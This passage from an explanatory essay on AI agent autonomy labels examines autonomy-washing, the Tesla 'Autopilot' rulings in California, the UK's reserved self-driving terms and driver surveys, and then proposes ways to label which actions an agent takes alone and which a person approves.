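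This assumption can determine which of two agents looks more autonomous. Suppose the first agent has one action at W4 and one at W1, and the second has two actions at W2. Their means are 2.5 and 2, so the first agent ranks higher. Now suppose the company considers the step from W1 to W2 especially large and numbers the five levels 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7. The order of the levels is the same, but the means become 4 and 5, so the second agent ranks higher.

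The median depends less on how the levels are numbered, but with an even number of actions it can still fall between two levels. A label of 2.5 would break J3016's rule against fractional levels, and the engineer could not tell from it whether to approve an action or supervise it.

### Autonomy-washing and related claims

Autonomy-washing means presenting a system as more autonomous than its design or permissions allow. The company would be autonomy-washing if it advertised an agent that "repairs your software by itself" when an engineer had to approve every merge.

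The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case of this kind in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but according to the SEC, the vast majority of orders required human intervention.

A company exaggerates a system's capability when it overstates how well the system works, regardless of who supervises it. Advertising that the maintenance agent finds every login fault would be an example. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

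A third practice is to label an ordinary chatbot or script as an agent. Gartner named this "agent washing" in June 2025 and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. The estimate is hard to assess because Gartner's announcement gave neither a list of the 130 nor a method for choosing them. Its poll of more than 3,400 webinar attendees covered their organisations' investments, not whether vendors' products were agents.

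One advertisement can claim that a product is autonomous, that it is capable, and that it is an agent, but each claim needs different evidence. An auditor can check the autonomy claim against permission settings and logs. She needs test results to check the capability claim. To decide whether the product is an agent at all, she can look at whether it chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

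Staufer and colleagues found gaps in developers' disclosures, so much of this evidence may not be public. A developer could also mislead people by quoting the researchers' index in an advertisement, because the level it gives for a configurable product may be higher than the one most customers use.

### From greenwashing to "autonowashing"

The term "autonowashing", for exaggerated autonomy, comes from driving. In *Autonowashing*, Dixon (2020) modelled the word on "greenwashing", which means making a product seem better for the environment than it is. Dixon defined autonowashing as a gap between how companies and the media present vehicle automation and what the system can do, and argued that such descriptions affect what people believe about a system and later how they use it.

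This definition refers to capabilities. In a later description quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Dixon added "human supervision needs". This matters for AI agents because a company can describe an agent's abilities accurately and still mislead people about how much supervision it needs. For example, an engineer who hears that an agent "can merge code" may reasonably assume that it is allowed to.

### The "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" case

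California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing called its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Both systems were SAE Level 2, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, so the driver had to pay constant attention.

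An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

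Neither suspension took effect. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The judge considered the driver's role as much as the car's abilities. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* quotes the judge as reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, and that this belief was wrong both technically and legally. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes a harsher passage, in which the judge said Tesla's naming followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using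 ambiguity to mislead consumers".

Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order. Tesla argues that the department presented no evidence that California consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without being warned that the car is not autonomous.

News outlets have not reported a decision in that suit, so the legal effect of such warnings may still change. For now, the DMV's ruling suggests that accurate instructions don't necessarily excuse a misleading name. A developer who sells a "fully autonomous" agent and lists the required approvals on a help page would rely on much the same defence as Tesla.

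### Who saw the claim

Where a company makes its claims can matter in court. Tesla buyers in California brought a separate lawsuit over the company's statement that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025, a district judge allowed them to sue as a group. She reasoned that buyers had probably seen the claim because Tesla sells directly to customers and communicates mainly through its website and Elon Musk's public statements.

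A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026. *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification* (Vadum, 2026) reports that the court found no proof that every buyer had seen the statement, because nobody had to visit the relevant web page to make a purchase. The judges contrasted this with a product label, which every purchaser "necessarily" has in front of him. They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

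An autonomy label that every customer must see before turning on an agent would therefore be easier to enforce than a level posted somewhere on a company's website. This gives cautious companies a reason to prefer the website, so a regulator who wants useful labels may have to specify where they appear.

### Reserved words in Great Britain

California acted after Tesla had used the names for years. In the UK, section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles that it has authorised as automated. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved word to promote or supply any other road vehicle, subject to certain defences.

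The government adopted the list of words on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations*. It contains eight terms, which Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* reproduces:

- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
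- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

The restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026).

Companies could evade a fixed list by inventing new words, so section 79 contains a broader offence covering marketing likely to confuse people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. The government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to this second offence instead of reserving them. Under section 81, a company can commit either offence anywhere in the world, so it cannot avoid the rules by publishing its advertisements abroad.

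The British approach is stricter than the Californian one in at least one respect. The California DMV accepted the name "Full Self-Driving" once Tesla added "(Supervised)". In Great Britain, the longer name would still contain a reserved term, so Tesla would probably need authorisation or one of the defences to use that name in car advertising.

Reserved words also have a weakness familiar from the driving levels, because their use depends on whether the vehicle is authorised, not on which feature is engaged. The maker of an authorised car could call it "self-driving" even if it drives itself only in certain conditions and needs a driver for the rest of the trip. ITS UK (2025), an industry association for transport technology, supported protecting some terms but warned that they could create further confusion because automated vehicles will have such a range of functions. Section 78 could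 help, because it allows the government to limit a word to vehicles of a particular description.

A similar rule for AI agents would require someone to authorise them. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose are the nearest equivalent, but they state a maximum level and do not cover every permission a customer might change. Reserving "autonomous" for certified agents would stop some false claims, but an engineer would still not know from the label whether her own installation can delete customer records.

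### What people infer from a name

Tesla's argument about actual confusion raises a question that Teoh (2020), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tested in *What's in a name?*, a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. Teoh showed drivers the names of Level 2 systems from five manufacturers, without naming the manufacturers, and asked what would be safe to do while using the systems.

For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while no more than 33% thought so for any of the other four names. About 6% thought they could safely nap with "Autopilot", compared with about 3% for the other names.

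All five systems left the driver with the same basic role, so the differences show that a name can influence what people expect. The word alone may not explain the whole gap, because many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot and may have answered based on its reputation. Participants saw no manuals or warnings, so the survey does not test Tesla's claim that its customers were properly informed.

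Even the less suggestive names misled many people, so a company that calls its product an "assistant" rather than "autonomous" should still check what customers think they have to do.

The company could easily test an agent's label by showing it to engineers who have never used the agent and asking what they would have to do for each of the six actions. An engineer who saw only "W4" and took it literally would be right about reading and testing and wrong about the other four. If she answered correctly on all six after reading a longer label, the extra words would be worth including.

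### Labels that are too low

A company can also mislead people by understating autonomy. The California case and the two British offences concern claims that overstate a vehicle's automation, but a low label can be just as valuable to a company when labels determine who has to pay, supervise or report.

Under Interface's proposal, for example, users bear most of the liability at the lower levels. A developer would then have a reason to describe an agent as a Level 2 assistant in the contract while advertising it as highly independent. If the maintenance agent deleted the wrong records, the developer could cite the contract and argue that the engineer should have been watching.

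The formula can help a company do this. Suppose duties begin at W3 and the law uses the mean of all kinds of action, rounded to the nearest level. The maintenance agent's mean of 2.67 rounds to W3. If the company lists merges into login code, payment code, search code and account code as four separate kinds of action, all at W2, the mean falls to 22/9, or 2.44. That rounds to W2, so the duties no longer apply, although the agent's permissions have not changed.

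A company can also obtain a low label through nominal approval. It might require an engineer to approve every action but send her so many requests that she accepts them without reading them. Its permission settings would support a label of W2, and a reviewer would need the logs to see that she had approved 300 actions in ten minutes. OpenClaw's users create a similar gap between design and use when they select "allow always".

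A regulator can reduce a company's incentive to understate its agent's autonomy level by tying duties to particular permissions instead of a summary level. A company would gain little from relabelling its agent under a rule such as "Any agent that can delete customer data without approval must keep a tested backup." For duties that must depend on one level, the highest permitted level is the safest basis, because a company cannot lower it by splitting actions or adding cautious ones. Using the highest level will impose some unnecessary duties on agents whose only W4 work is harmless, so the regulator would need an exemption for work such as isolated tests.

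### Four labels a company could defend

A public label doesn't have to be a calculated number. Each of these labels is accurate for the maintenance agent.

| Type of label | Wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | "Runs tests at W4 in an isolated environment" | The company can pick its most flattering task |
| Range | "W1 to W4" | A reader can't match levels to actions |
| Highest level with exceptions | "Up to W4. An engineer supervises code edits, approves merges and customer emails, and deletes customer records herself." | Other people may quote only the first three words |
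| Short table | One row for each human role | It doesn't fit in a headline or a spreadsheet column |

A label with a task and conditions works like a usage specification in J3016 and is best for an agent with one main job. For a general-purpose agent, it is accurate only about the part of the agent's work it covers. A company could advertise the tests and leave out the emails without writing anything false.

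The range is short and shows readers that the agent works at different levels. But the range would be the same under an absurd arrangement in which the company let the agent delete customer records on its own and reserved all test runs for a person.

The highest level with exceptions is the best choice when there is room for a sentence or two. Forgetting an exception is also fairly safe. If the company forgets to mention that merges need approval, the engineer expects the agent to merge by itself and is surprised by a request for approval. If the company had started from the lowest level and listed the more autonomous actions as exceptions, forgetting one would lead her to believe that a person was checking work that nobody checked. The default meaning of a label should therefore be that the agent acts alone unless otherwise stated, which is the opposite of the safe default for a permission.

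The exceptions have to appear next to the level, in type of the same size. Otherwise "Up to W4" becomes the product's name and the exceptions become small print, as Tesla's warnings did.

The short table takes more space but is the easiest to use:

| What the engineer does | Actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Reading internal error reports; running isolated tests |
| Supervises | Editing code on a separate branch |
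| Approves first | Merging login code; emailing customers |
| Does it herself | Deleting customer records |

It needs no level numbers, so a reader doesn't have to learn a scale or wonder whose it is. The company should add the date and the version of the agent's settings, because changing one permission could make a row false.

A developer who sells the agent to many companies can't fill in this table for all of them. It can instead publish two columns, one for the settings the agent has on delivery and one for the most autonomous settings a customer can choose. If the agent is delivered set to ask before every merge, but customers can switch that off, the entries would be "W2" and "W4". A buyer could then see how much autonomy the agent has on delivery and how much a colleague could carelessly give it.
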